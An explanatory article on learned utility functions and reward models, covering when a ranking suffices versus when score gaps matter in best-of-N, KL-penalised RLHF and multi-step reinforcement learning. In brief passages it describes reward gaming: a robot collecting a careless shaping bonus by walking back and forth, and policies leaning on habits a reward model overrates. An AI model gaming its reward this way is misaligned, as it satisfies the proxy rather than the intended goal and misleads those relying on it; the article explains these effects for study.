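# Learned utility functions as proxies for rankings in reinforcement learning and recommendation

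## What is a learned utility function, and why is a ranking usually the point of it?

A utility function gives each alternative in a set a number, which is higher the more a person likes that alternative. An alternative can be anything a person could rank, such as a film, an answer to a question, a robot's next movement, or a trajectory (a sequence of movements). Economists have long used utility functions to describe how people choose. Machine learning engineers estimate them from data, usually records of which of two alternatives somebody picked, and then act on the estimate. For example, a streaming service sorts its catalogue by predicted utility, and a company trains its chatbot to give answers with high predicted utility. In both cases, the learned function is a proxy for the true one, which nobody can observe.

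Such systems often use only the order of the numbers. To choose the film at the top of a page, the service only has to find the one with the highest score, and whether that score is 8.3 or 830 makes no difference to what the viewer sees. How well a proxy ranks is a separate question from how accurate its numbers are, because numbers that are far off can still give a perfect ranking, and small errors can put the wrong alternative on top.

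### When preferences fit into numbers

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) calls one person's strict preferences among alternatives consistent if they meet two conditions. First, the person never prefers both x to y and y to x. Second, if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Economists often state the same requirement using the relation "at least as good as", which must be complete and transitive. Complete means that, of any two alternatives, one is at least as good as the other (ties are allowed). Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

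A function u represents these preferences if u(x) > u(y) holds exactly when the person prefers x to y. For a finite set of alternatives, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are consistent. One such function scores each alternative by the number of alternatives it beats. If x beats y, then x also beats everything that y beats, so x has a higher score. Two alternatives that tie beat the same alternatives, so they have the same score.

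Infinite sets can need one more condition. The usual counterexample is the lexicographic preference, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, in which one good has absolute priority over another. Someone with this preference compares two bundles by the amount of good 1 and looks at good 2 only to break a tie. If the amounts can be any real numbers, a utility function would need a separate stretch of the number line for each amount of good 1, to hold the bundles that differ only in good 2. These stretches cannot overlap, and each contains a fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

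The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function represents such a preference, and he also found the condition that rules it out, which is continuity. Preferences are continuous if a small enough change to x or y never reverses a strict preference between them. Roughly, Debreu's 1954 representation theorem is that complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have a continuous utility function. Continuity matters for alternatives that vary smoothly, such as the movements of a robot arm, but hardly matters for a chatbot's answers, because texts of finite length form a countable set, and complete and transitive preferences over a countable set always have a utility function.

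Real people break these conditions, and Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss several reasons. One is that people can't always detect small differences. Somebody may notice no difference between a room at 20 degrees and one at 20.5, or between 20.5 and 21, and still clearly prefer 21 to 20. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed handling this with a threshold, so that a person reports a preference for x over y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than some fixed amount. Another reason is noise, which makes a person misjudge one of the two alternatives. A third is that one person may have several utility functions, such as one for room temperature when exercising and another for when relaxing, and answer sometimes from one and sometimes from the other. In the first two cases it still makes sense to speak of a true utility behind the answers, but in the third it is less clear what a single learned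 number should represent.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

If a utility function u represents a person's preferences, so does g(u) for any increasing function g. Doubling all the values, cubing them, or taking their logarithms if they are positive leaves every comparison unchanged. Choices between sure alternatives therefore determine utility only up to an increasing transformation. Benavoli and Azzimonti draw the usual conclusion and treat utility as ordinal, meaning that the relative ranking of two items matters but the size of the difference in their utilities does not.

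Cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Only transformations that multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserve this information, because they keep the ratios between gaps the same. The sizes matter when choosing between gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Oslo and Oslo to staying at home. This order doesn't determine whether the traveller would give up a guaranteed trip to Oslo for a coin flip between Rome and home. That depends on how the gap between Oslo and home compares with the gap between Rome and Oslo.

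The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches the history of this distinction in economics. Vilfredo Pareto's work replaced pleasure with preference as the basic notion. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen argued that economists should drop cardinal utility altogether. Frank Ramsey had already devised a formal way to measure the strength of preferences in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised another in 1944, based on preferences between gambles. So cardinal utility is a legitimate notion, but measuring it takes more than knowing which things somebody prefers to others.

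### Why learn numbers to get an order

The data in machine learning are also mostly ordinal. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) cites the psychometric literature for the reason, which is that people struggle to give numerical scores but can say quite reliably which of several things they prefer. It may seem odd to learn numerical utilities when the inputs are comparisons and the output is a ranking.

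Scores are easy to sort. A catalogue of 10,000 films has almost 50 million pairs, but 10,000 scores are enough to order every pair. Scores also cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, even if the data contain such cycles, because "greater than" is transitive.

A score can also extend to alternatives that nobody has compared, provided that it depends on their features and not just their names. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with an imaginary subject, Alice, whose utility for the temperature at home has three local peaks, one each for exercise, work and relaxing. They used her answers about pairs of temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees to predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. Their model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar temperatures have similar utilities and estimates its own uncertainty. After 19 answers, none involving 18 degrees, its estimate of the difference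 in utility, u(20) − u(18), still spread over both positive and negative values. After 40 answers, none comparing 18 with 20 directly, the estimated probability that Alice prefers 20 was close to 1.

Finally, an optimiser can use scores to improve a robot's behaviour through many small changes. It compares the scores before and after each change to check whether the change helped, so a human doesn't have to judge every one.

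### Learning the comparisons directly

*Preference Learning*, by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, divides the field into methods that learn a utility function and methods that learn a preference relation, which is a function that takes two alternatives and predicts which is better. A preference relation is easier to learn because each comparison in the data is a ready-made training example, whereas for a utility function it is only a constraint on two unknown numbers. But the predicted comparisons may not be transitive, and if they form a cycle they do not define a ranking. One can then look for the ranking that conflicts with the fewest predicted pairs, but this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier suggest simple voting as a workable substitute. In the Borda count, an alternative gets points for the others that it beats,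 and the alternatives are ranked by their totals, so this method also relies on numerical scores.

The relational approach uses a function of two arguments, so it can represent circular preferences, which a utility function cannot. Such preferences can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. However, Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a method that doesn't assume transitivity needs a lot of data to learn it where it does hold.

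The two approaches are closely related, because any utility function u can also be used to compare two items by taking the difference u(x) − u(y). Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe an early design by Gerald Tesauro that uses this relationship. Tesauro trained a neural network on comparisons between pairs of states to tell which state was better. The network had two identical halves, one for each state, so after training, one half could be used alone as a utility function to score a single state.

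### The Bradley–Terry model, reward models and policies

To get from noisy comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how utilities produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that somebody picks x over y to be a logistic function of the difference in utility:

Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A utility difference of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, a difference of 2 raises it to 88%, and a difference of 7 raises it to 99.9%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic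 distribution. If that difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, which behaves much the same.

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the fit, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes. The paper also proves that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, with more weight on pairs that occur often in the data. For the three annotators above, with every pair equally common, the fitted model gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts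 50% for each pair, so it shows no sign of the circle.

A single choice between two options shows only which one was preferred. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the frequency of choices also indicates how far apart the options' utilities are, so being chosen 99.9% of the time implies a larger gap than being chosen 73% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore have a cardinal meaning, but it depends on the model's assumption about noise. If that assumption is wrong, the fitted gaps will be wrong, but the order may well still be correct.

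Search and recommendation engineers use the same formula. RankNet, a neural network for ranking, scores two items and uses the formula to turn the difference between their scores into a probability (it is a baseline in Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier's 2019 paper, *Analogy-Based Preference Learning with Kernels*). In work on language models, the learned utility function is called a reward model, and it scores answers to prompts. This setting is quite different from the sports leagues for which statisticians first used Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues compare it with a public arena in which 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, so that each had a long record. In reward modelling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model instead computes the score from features of the text, so it can also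 score new answers.

The reward model is usually a means to train a policy, the rule that chooses an action or an answer. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then adjust the policy so that its outputs score well. They could instead train the policy directly on the judgements, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives practical reasons for using a reward model: developers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning, they can test it on its own, and the policy can keep training on cases that no human has judged. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N, the system draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

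### What it means for a proxy to be accurate

A learned utility function is seldom the end product. People often use it to sort alternatives or pick the best one, which depends only on their order. Best-of-N, for example, picks the same winner from a given set of answers under any increasing transformation of the scores. Sun and colleagues call this principle "order consistency". They argue that a reward model need only match the true reward up to a monotonic transformation for methods that sample answers and select among them, and for contextual bandits, which are problems with one choice per situation and an immediate reward. They do not claim this for every use, and some uses depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

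If the aim is a ranking, the natural measure is rank accuracy, the share of pairs of alternatives that the proxy puts in the same order as the true utility. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier use its complement, the ranking loss, which is the number of inverted pairs divided by the number of all pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n items. Value accuracy instead measures how close the proxy's numbers are to the true utilities, for instance by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error across the alternatives.

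The same split appears when the utility function has a known form. Suppose utility is linear, meaning that each alternative's utility is a weighted sum of its features. One can measure the learned function's error by counting how many new pairs it orders wrongly, or by measuring how far the learned weights are from the true ones. Close weights give close values, at least for features of limited size, but wrong weights can still give the right order. If two features always rise and fall together across the alternatives, any positive weights on them produce the same ranking, so comparisons can't reveal the true weights. This hardly matters for a system that only sorts, and the order is often easier to learn from comparisons than the weights are.

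### Four alternatives and two proxies

A small example shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. It has four alternatives, A to D, and two proxies, P and Q.

| | True utility | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 9.6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Root mean squared error | | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| Alternative with the top score | A | A | B |
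| True utility lost by choosing it | | 0 | 1 |

P is wrong by 6 on A, by 6 on B and by 1 on D, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 4.3 across the four options. Q is wrong by 0.6 on A and on B and exact on the others, so its error is about 0.42, roughly a tenth of P's. Yet P leads to the best choice, while anyone who follows Q picks B and loses one unit of true utility. The true utility lost by acting on a proxy is called regret.

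P's numbers are places in the ranking, counted from the bottom. Ahmadi Fahandar and Hüllermeier describe a method, expected rank regression, that also derives scores from places. It divides each item's position in a training ranking by the number of items plus one, then fits an ordinary regression to the results. They call this conversion of ranks into numerical scores questionable, but note that the method has done quite well in empirical studies, especially when the training rankings are about the same length.

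Part of P's error comes only from its units, and a fair comparison should exclude it. Multiplying P's scores by 3.7 and subtracting 4 gives the best linear fit to the true utilities and reduces the error to about 1.3, which is still three times Q's. The remaining error arises because P puts equal steps between neighbours, while the true steps are 1, 7 and 2. Read as Bradley–Terry scores, P's original numbers imply that people pick B over C 73% of the time, while the true utilities imply 99.9%.

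Rank accuracy is also limited because it counts every pair equally, however much their utilities differ. A proxy that swaps only B and C also scores 5 out of 6. The swap does no harm for a single pick, since A stays on top, but anyone who wants the best two alternatives now gets A and C and loses 7 in utility. Alovisetti and colleagues call a ranking ε-accurate if it inverts only pairs whose true utilities differ by less than ε. Q's ranking meets this criterion for any ε above 1, while the ranking with B and C swapped meets it only for an ε above 7.

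### From values to ranks, but not back

Accurate proxy values guarantee a fairly accurate ranking. Suppose every proxy value lies within e of the true utility, and u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than 2e. The proxy's value for x is at least u(x) − e, which is larger than u(y) + e, the most its value for y can be. The proxy therefore ranks x above y. This holds for every pair whose true utilities differ by more than 2e, so the ranking is ε-accurate for any ε above 2e.

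The same reasoning limits the regret. Let x be the alternative with the highest true utility and z the one with the highest proxy value. The true utility of z is at least its proxy value minus e. That proxy value is at least as high as x's, which is at least u(x) − e. Hence u(z) ≥ u(x) − 2e, so choosing z instead of x loses at most 2e in utility.

For Q the largest error is 0.6, so the guarantee covers all pairs more than 1.2 apart. A and B, which are only 1 apart, are the only pair outside the guarantee and the only pair that Q ranks in the wrong order. The resulting loss of 1 is within the limit of 1.2. For P the largest error is 6, so the guarantee would cover only pairs more than 12 apart, and even the best and worst alternatives are closer than that. The guarantee therefore covers no pairs for P, although P ranks all of them correctly.

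In practice nobody knows the largest error, and developers report averages. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) covers this case with a proof that lowering a reward model's mean squared error also lowers an upper bound on how often it misorders pairs. This is roughly because the proxy can invert a pair with a gap of g only if its errors on the two alternatives differ by at least g. In a large set with mean squared error m, the squared difference between two errors averages at most about 2m. So at most a share of about 2m/g² of the pairs can be both at least g apart and in the wrong order. With Q's mean squared error of 0.18 and a gap of 3, that is 4%.

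This is useful, but a lower ceiling on the number of mistakes does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Going from P to Q, for example, cuts the error to a tenth but adds an inverted pair. The average error can also stay low despite one large error. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, one film that the proxy overrates by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, yet a search for the highest score may return that film.

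Perfect rank accuracy, however, is compatible with a value error of any size. If we replace each of the four true utilities with its exponential, A to D get roughly 22,026, 8,103, 7.4 and 1. All six pairs are still in the right order, but the root mean squared error is now above 11,000, and a steeper increasing function would make it larger still. The relative sizes of the gaps also change. A's lead over B was the smallest of the three steps in the true utilities and is now the largest.

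## Which downstream uses depend only on the order?

Replacing the four true utilities with their exponentials made the values very inaccurate but left A on top, so a service that shows only the best alternative would still show A. The same change can alter what a system does if it averages scores over uncertain outcomes, adds them up over time, or uses them in a training formula.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to answer this question by identifying, for each use, which changes to the numbers leave the result exactly the same. Several utility functions may fit the same preference data, but if they differ only by such changes, a developer can use any of them and get the same result for that use.

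### Picking, sorting and shortlisting

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged, so the sorted catalogue, its first k entries (a top-k list) and its first entry all stay the same. The transformation can differ between users, as long as no list mixes scores from different users. For example, a streaming service could double one subscriber's scores and exponentiate another's, and both would see the same pages as before. Rounding predicted ratings to whole stars is not strictly increasing. It never reverses a pair of items, but it creates ties, and something other than the score then decides the order of the tied items.

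The order is enough only when scores are compared just with each other. An auction that multiplies a predicted click rate by a bid needs the values themselves, as does a rule that hides everything below a fixed score.

Picking a single winner from a fixed set requires only the top item, not the full order. The rest of the order matters when the set changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

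Best-of-N picks from a new random set each time, so it uses the whole order. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived the probability that it returns a given answer y. If no two answers have the same score, their formula simplifies to

Pr(y) = (F(y) + π(y))^N − F(y)^N

Here π(y) is the probability that a single draw gives y, and F(y) is the probability that it gives an answer with a lower score. The first term is the probability that none of the N draws scores higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower. The scores affect the result only through F, which depends only on their order.

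Suppose a policy produces A, B, C and D equally often, and N is 4. Best-of-N with the true utilities returns A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%, for an average true utility of 9.2. Proxy P has the same order, so it gives the same percentages. Proxy Q swaps A and B, which lowers the average to 8.8. As with users, a proxy can apply a different increasing transformation to the true utilities for each prompt without changing which answer is selected, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

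If a system adds several scores together before it sorts, an increasing transformation of each score can change the final ranking. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose one answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers have the same total score, about 4.4 above the references. Replacing each score with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference preserves each model's ranking, but now the first answer has the higher total, because its probabilities multiply to 0.81 and the second answer's multiply to only about 0.45.

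### Choosing between gambles

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between C for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of D. The gamble's true expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, while C's is 2, so the gamble is better. Under proxy P, the gamble's expected utility is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 and C's is 2, so anyone who follows P turns the gamble down. Under Q, the gamble's expected utility is 2.8 and C's is 2, so anyone who follows Q makes the right choice, even though Q inverts one pair.

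C's true utility is a fifth of the way from D's to A's, so the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of A is above 20%. In P, C is a third of the way up, so maximizing P means wrongly rejecting the gamble whenever that chance is between 20% and 33%, including at 30%. Maximizing Q leads to this mistake only when the chance is between 20% and 21.3%.

The same reasoning shows why only changes that preserve cardinal utility leave the ranking of all gambles intact. For any alternative x between the best and the worst, some gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise is exactly as good as x. This p equals the difference in utility between x and the worst, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. Two utility functions that agree on all gambles must give the same p for every x, so one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Von Neumann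 and Morgenstern proved this result, and such a change is called a positive affine transformation.

A policy that picks its answers at random is also a gamble over those answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) extends the result to policies that handle many prompts. Two reward functions rank all such policies in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The multiple must be the same for every prompt because it determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another.

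Finding the best policy requires much less information than ranking all policies. An unrestricted policy does best by always giving the highest-utility answer to each prompt, and any increasing transformation of the utility function leaves that answer on top. But language model developers rarely train without restrictions.

### Training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, the training objective is to maximise

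Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all answers y, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and r is the reward. The solution is well known:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of π\*(y) and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this substitution, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

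In the formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. A nonlinear transformation, such as squaring positive scores, generally changes the relative probabilities in a way that no choice of β can undo.

The formula can also be solved for the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the rearranged equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. If β is fixed and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the equation determines the reward except for β log Z, which is constant for each prompt. Adding a constant per prompt is therefore the only change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same.

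The four alternatives show how much the gaps can matter. With a uniform reference policy and β = 2, training on the true utilities gives a policy that picks A 61% of the time and B 37%, for an average true utility of about 9.5. With P's scores, the policy picks A only 46% of the time, B 28%, C 17% and D 10%, and the average falls to about 7.4. With Q's scores, the average is about 9.3, even though Q ranks A and B in the wrong order. Q is therefore the better proxy for this training, although P is better for best-of-4.

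Most of P's loss comes from its narrow range of scores, which makes the penalty too strong. Lowering β to about 0.74 moves P's policy as far from the reference, in KL divergence, as the policy trained on the true utilities, and raises its average to about 9.3. A developer who tries several values of β and measures the results would recover most of the loss. The remaining gap of 0.2 comes from P's equal steps, which no value of β can correct.

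Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a nonlinear transformation on real models. In their example, one answer beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley–Terry scores and β = 1, training raises the probability of the second answer relative to the first by a factor of 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the factor is 1.01.

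They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with both kinds of reward, once to be helpful and once to be harmless. At every distance from the starting model, answers from the policy trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model's more often, according to two separate evaluator models. That policy also relied less on habits that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference answer's score without applying the curve did not change the results, as the formula predicts for a constant per prompt. The two rewards rank the answers to each prompt identically, so the order cannot explain the improvement. The experiment also shows that the gaps between scores in a fitted Bradley–Terry model are not necessarily the best ones to train on.

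*BOND* (2024) connects this formula with best-of-N by showing that best-of-N gives the same distribution as KL-penalised training with a particular reward, roughly the logarithm of an answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers. Percentiles depend only on the order, so converting scores to percentiles removes the gaps between the original scores before the formula applies the exponential.

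### Rewards that add up over time

So far, each choice has ended with a single score. In many reinforcement learning tasks, an agent instead receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, called the return. Changing the reward values can then change which choice is best, even if the ranking of the rewards stays the same.

A proxy can rank all individual steps correctly and still lead an agent to choose the worse path. Suppose one path gives rewards of 3 and 3, and another gives 5 and 0. The first path is better, with a total of 6 against 5. Squaring the rewards preserves their order but changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the second path now looks better.

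Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change the order of paths, because longer paths receive the constant more times. Suppose a two-step path has a total reward of 6, and a four-step path with a reward of 1 at each step has a total of 4. If we add 2 to every step, the two-step path's total becomes 10 and the four-step path's becomes 12.

One way around this is to score whole trajectories instead of steps. In an environment without chance, the agent then only has to find the highest-scoring trajectory, so the order is enough. But if actions have uncertain results, a policy can lead to different trajectories with different probabilities, and the gaps between their scores matter again. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions on a grid of nine squares. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both reward functions have the same best policy. If it sometimes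 slips, the best policies differ, because under one of the reward functions it should take a route with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to step rewards are harmless even though they change how the steps rank. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the most important kind in 1999. Engineers often want to give an agent extra reward for progress, because a reward that comes only at the goal gives it little guidance along the way. But with a careless bonus, such as a point for every step towards a door and no penalty for stepping away, a robot can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

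Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to a step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. When we add up the agent's bonuses with these weights, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains after T steps. In an endless task with bounded potentials and a discount below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves the order of all policies, including which is best.

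In the two-path example without discounting, suppose the state in the middle of the second path has a potential of −4 and all other states have a potential of 0. The second path's rewards change from 5 and 0 to 1 and 4, so its first step goes from having the highest reward of the four steps to having the lowest. The path's total is still 5, so the first path, with a total of 6, still ranks higher.

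*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in tasks that end, final states need a potential of zero. Otherwise, the leftover term can favour one ending over another. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the bonuses around a loop need not sum to zero. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, every step earns a bonus of 1, even when the agent moves in circles. Circling still gives no advantage, because every policy in an endless task collects the same total discounted bonus of 10.

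Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other additive bonus will change the optimal policies for some combination of rewards and environment. Apart from trivial variations, shaping is the only additive change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the task is unknown, though it can affect how fast an agent learns.

More changes to the reward function are safe when the environment is known. Skalse and colleagues describe one called S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and the reward is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. A reward of 2 in both cases has the same expected value, so no policy's expected return changes. But the two reward functions are equivalent only at those odds. In an environment where the action leads to the first state 90% of the time, they give it expected values of 3.6 and 2.

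Optimal policies stay the same under any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best in every state, which allows far more than shaping. Policies that choose better actions more often, but not always, are more sensitive. For two standard kinds of these policies, with the degree of randomness fixed, only shaping and redistribution have no effect. Rescaling the rewards changes such policies, as it does in training with a KL penalty.

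With unlimited data and a fixed environment, most of the data sources the paper studies determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons of trajectories are an exception because they reveal only an order, which is not enough when outcomes involve chance. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons are enough, because the frequencies of those choices also show how much better one trajectory is than another.

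*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the complete list of changes to a reward function that preserve the order of all policies in an environment, not just the best policy. These changes are shaping, redistribution, multiplication by a positive number, and any combination of these.

| Use | Changes that leave the result the same | A change that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best, sorting, top-k lists | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each user | Rounding, which creates ties |
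| Best-of-N | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Swapping two answers |
| Sorting by the sum of two scores | One positive factor for both scores, plus a constant for each | Curving or rescaling only one score |
| Choosing between gambles | A positive factor plus a constant | Replacing utilities with ranks |
| Ordering all policies over many prompts | One positive factor for all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt | A different factor for each prompt |
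| Optimal policy with a KL penalty, β fixed | A constant for each prompt | Rescaling, which acts like a change in β; any curve |
| Optimal policy over many steps | Shaping, redistribution, a positive factor, and anything else that keeps the same actions best | Squaring the step rewards |
| Ordering all policies over many steps | Shaping, redistribution and a positive factor | Adding a constant to each step in tasks that end at different times |

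### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Ordinary value accuracy is a poor way to compare step rewards, because it counts harmless changes as errors. *STARC* gives two extreme cases. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number changes its values greatly but preserves the order of all policies. Multiplying it by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two functions that are almost equal in value but order the policies in opposite ways.

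Gleave and colleagues built the first distance that takes this into account, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form by adding and subtracting average rewards for the states at either end of a step, which cancels any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of steps, which removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for functions that differ only by shaping and a positive factor, and 1 for exact opposites. It is 0.27 for the two grid rewards that disagree only when the agent can slip.

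A small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret, provided that the steps used to compute the distance cover those that the optimal policies take. In one experiment, an agent had to find its way around a wall, and researchers trained policies on rewards learned in four ways. Two of these rewards were 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on them earned about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. The other two were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their policies earned −27 and −31.

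The researchers also designed a reward to make the method fail. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was larger than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on steps from random movement, but the policy trained on it earned −30. Adding an expert's movements to the sample brought in steps from that region and raised the distance to 0.40.

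EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it cannot account for redistribution and can be positive for two reward functions that order policies identically. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances do account for redistribution. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions order all policies in the same way, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. EPIC gives no such lower bound. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

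STARC distances between reward functions are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The values were too high, but their order was as expected, which is enough for choosing the closest reward function.

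Neither distance is designed for uses that need only the order of single alternatives. If we apply EPIC's correlation formula directly to the utilities of A to D, P is at distance 0.15 from the true utilities and Q at 0.05. By this measure Q is the better proxy, which is right for gambles and KL-penalised training but wrong for picking the best alternative.

### Is the order enough for optimisation?

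Sun and colleagues justify order consistency by stating that a monotonic transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". This is right for best-of-N. Their condition is stronger than best-of-N needs, because it also requires the correct order between answers to different prompts, which best-of-N never compares.

In contextual bandits, the best policy depends only on the order of the rewards, because it takes the top action in each situation. During learning, however, the gaps between rewards can also matter. For example, an algorithm that explores by trying actions with probabilities based on their estimated rewards will behave differently if the gaps change.

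Training with a KL penalty is the important exception, since it is a common way to use a reward model and also involves only one choice per prompt. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result for this case. If a reward preserves the true order, the optimal policy under the penalty has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy, because the factor exp(r/β) shifts probability from worse answers to better ones. The proof assumes that the answers are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each of them some probability.

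The guarantee does not cover the size of the improvement. In the example with four alternatives, the uniform reference policy has an average true utility of 5.25, and training on P with β = 2 raises it to about 7.4. Dividing P's scores by 100 leaves all six pairs in the right order, but the same training raises the average only to 5.27.

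## Can a ranking be learned from comparisons more easily than the values?

Learning a ranking from comparisons requires weaker assumptions than learning the values. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, compares the two tasks for utility functions that are weighted sums of features. It concludes that "prediction is easier than estimation", meaning that it is easier to predict which of two alternatives somebody will prefer than to recover the weights. However, prediction does not always take fewer comparisons. When two alternatives are almost equally good, estimating the gap between them takes far fewer answers than finding out which is better.

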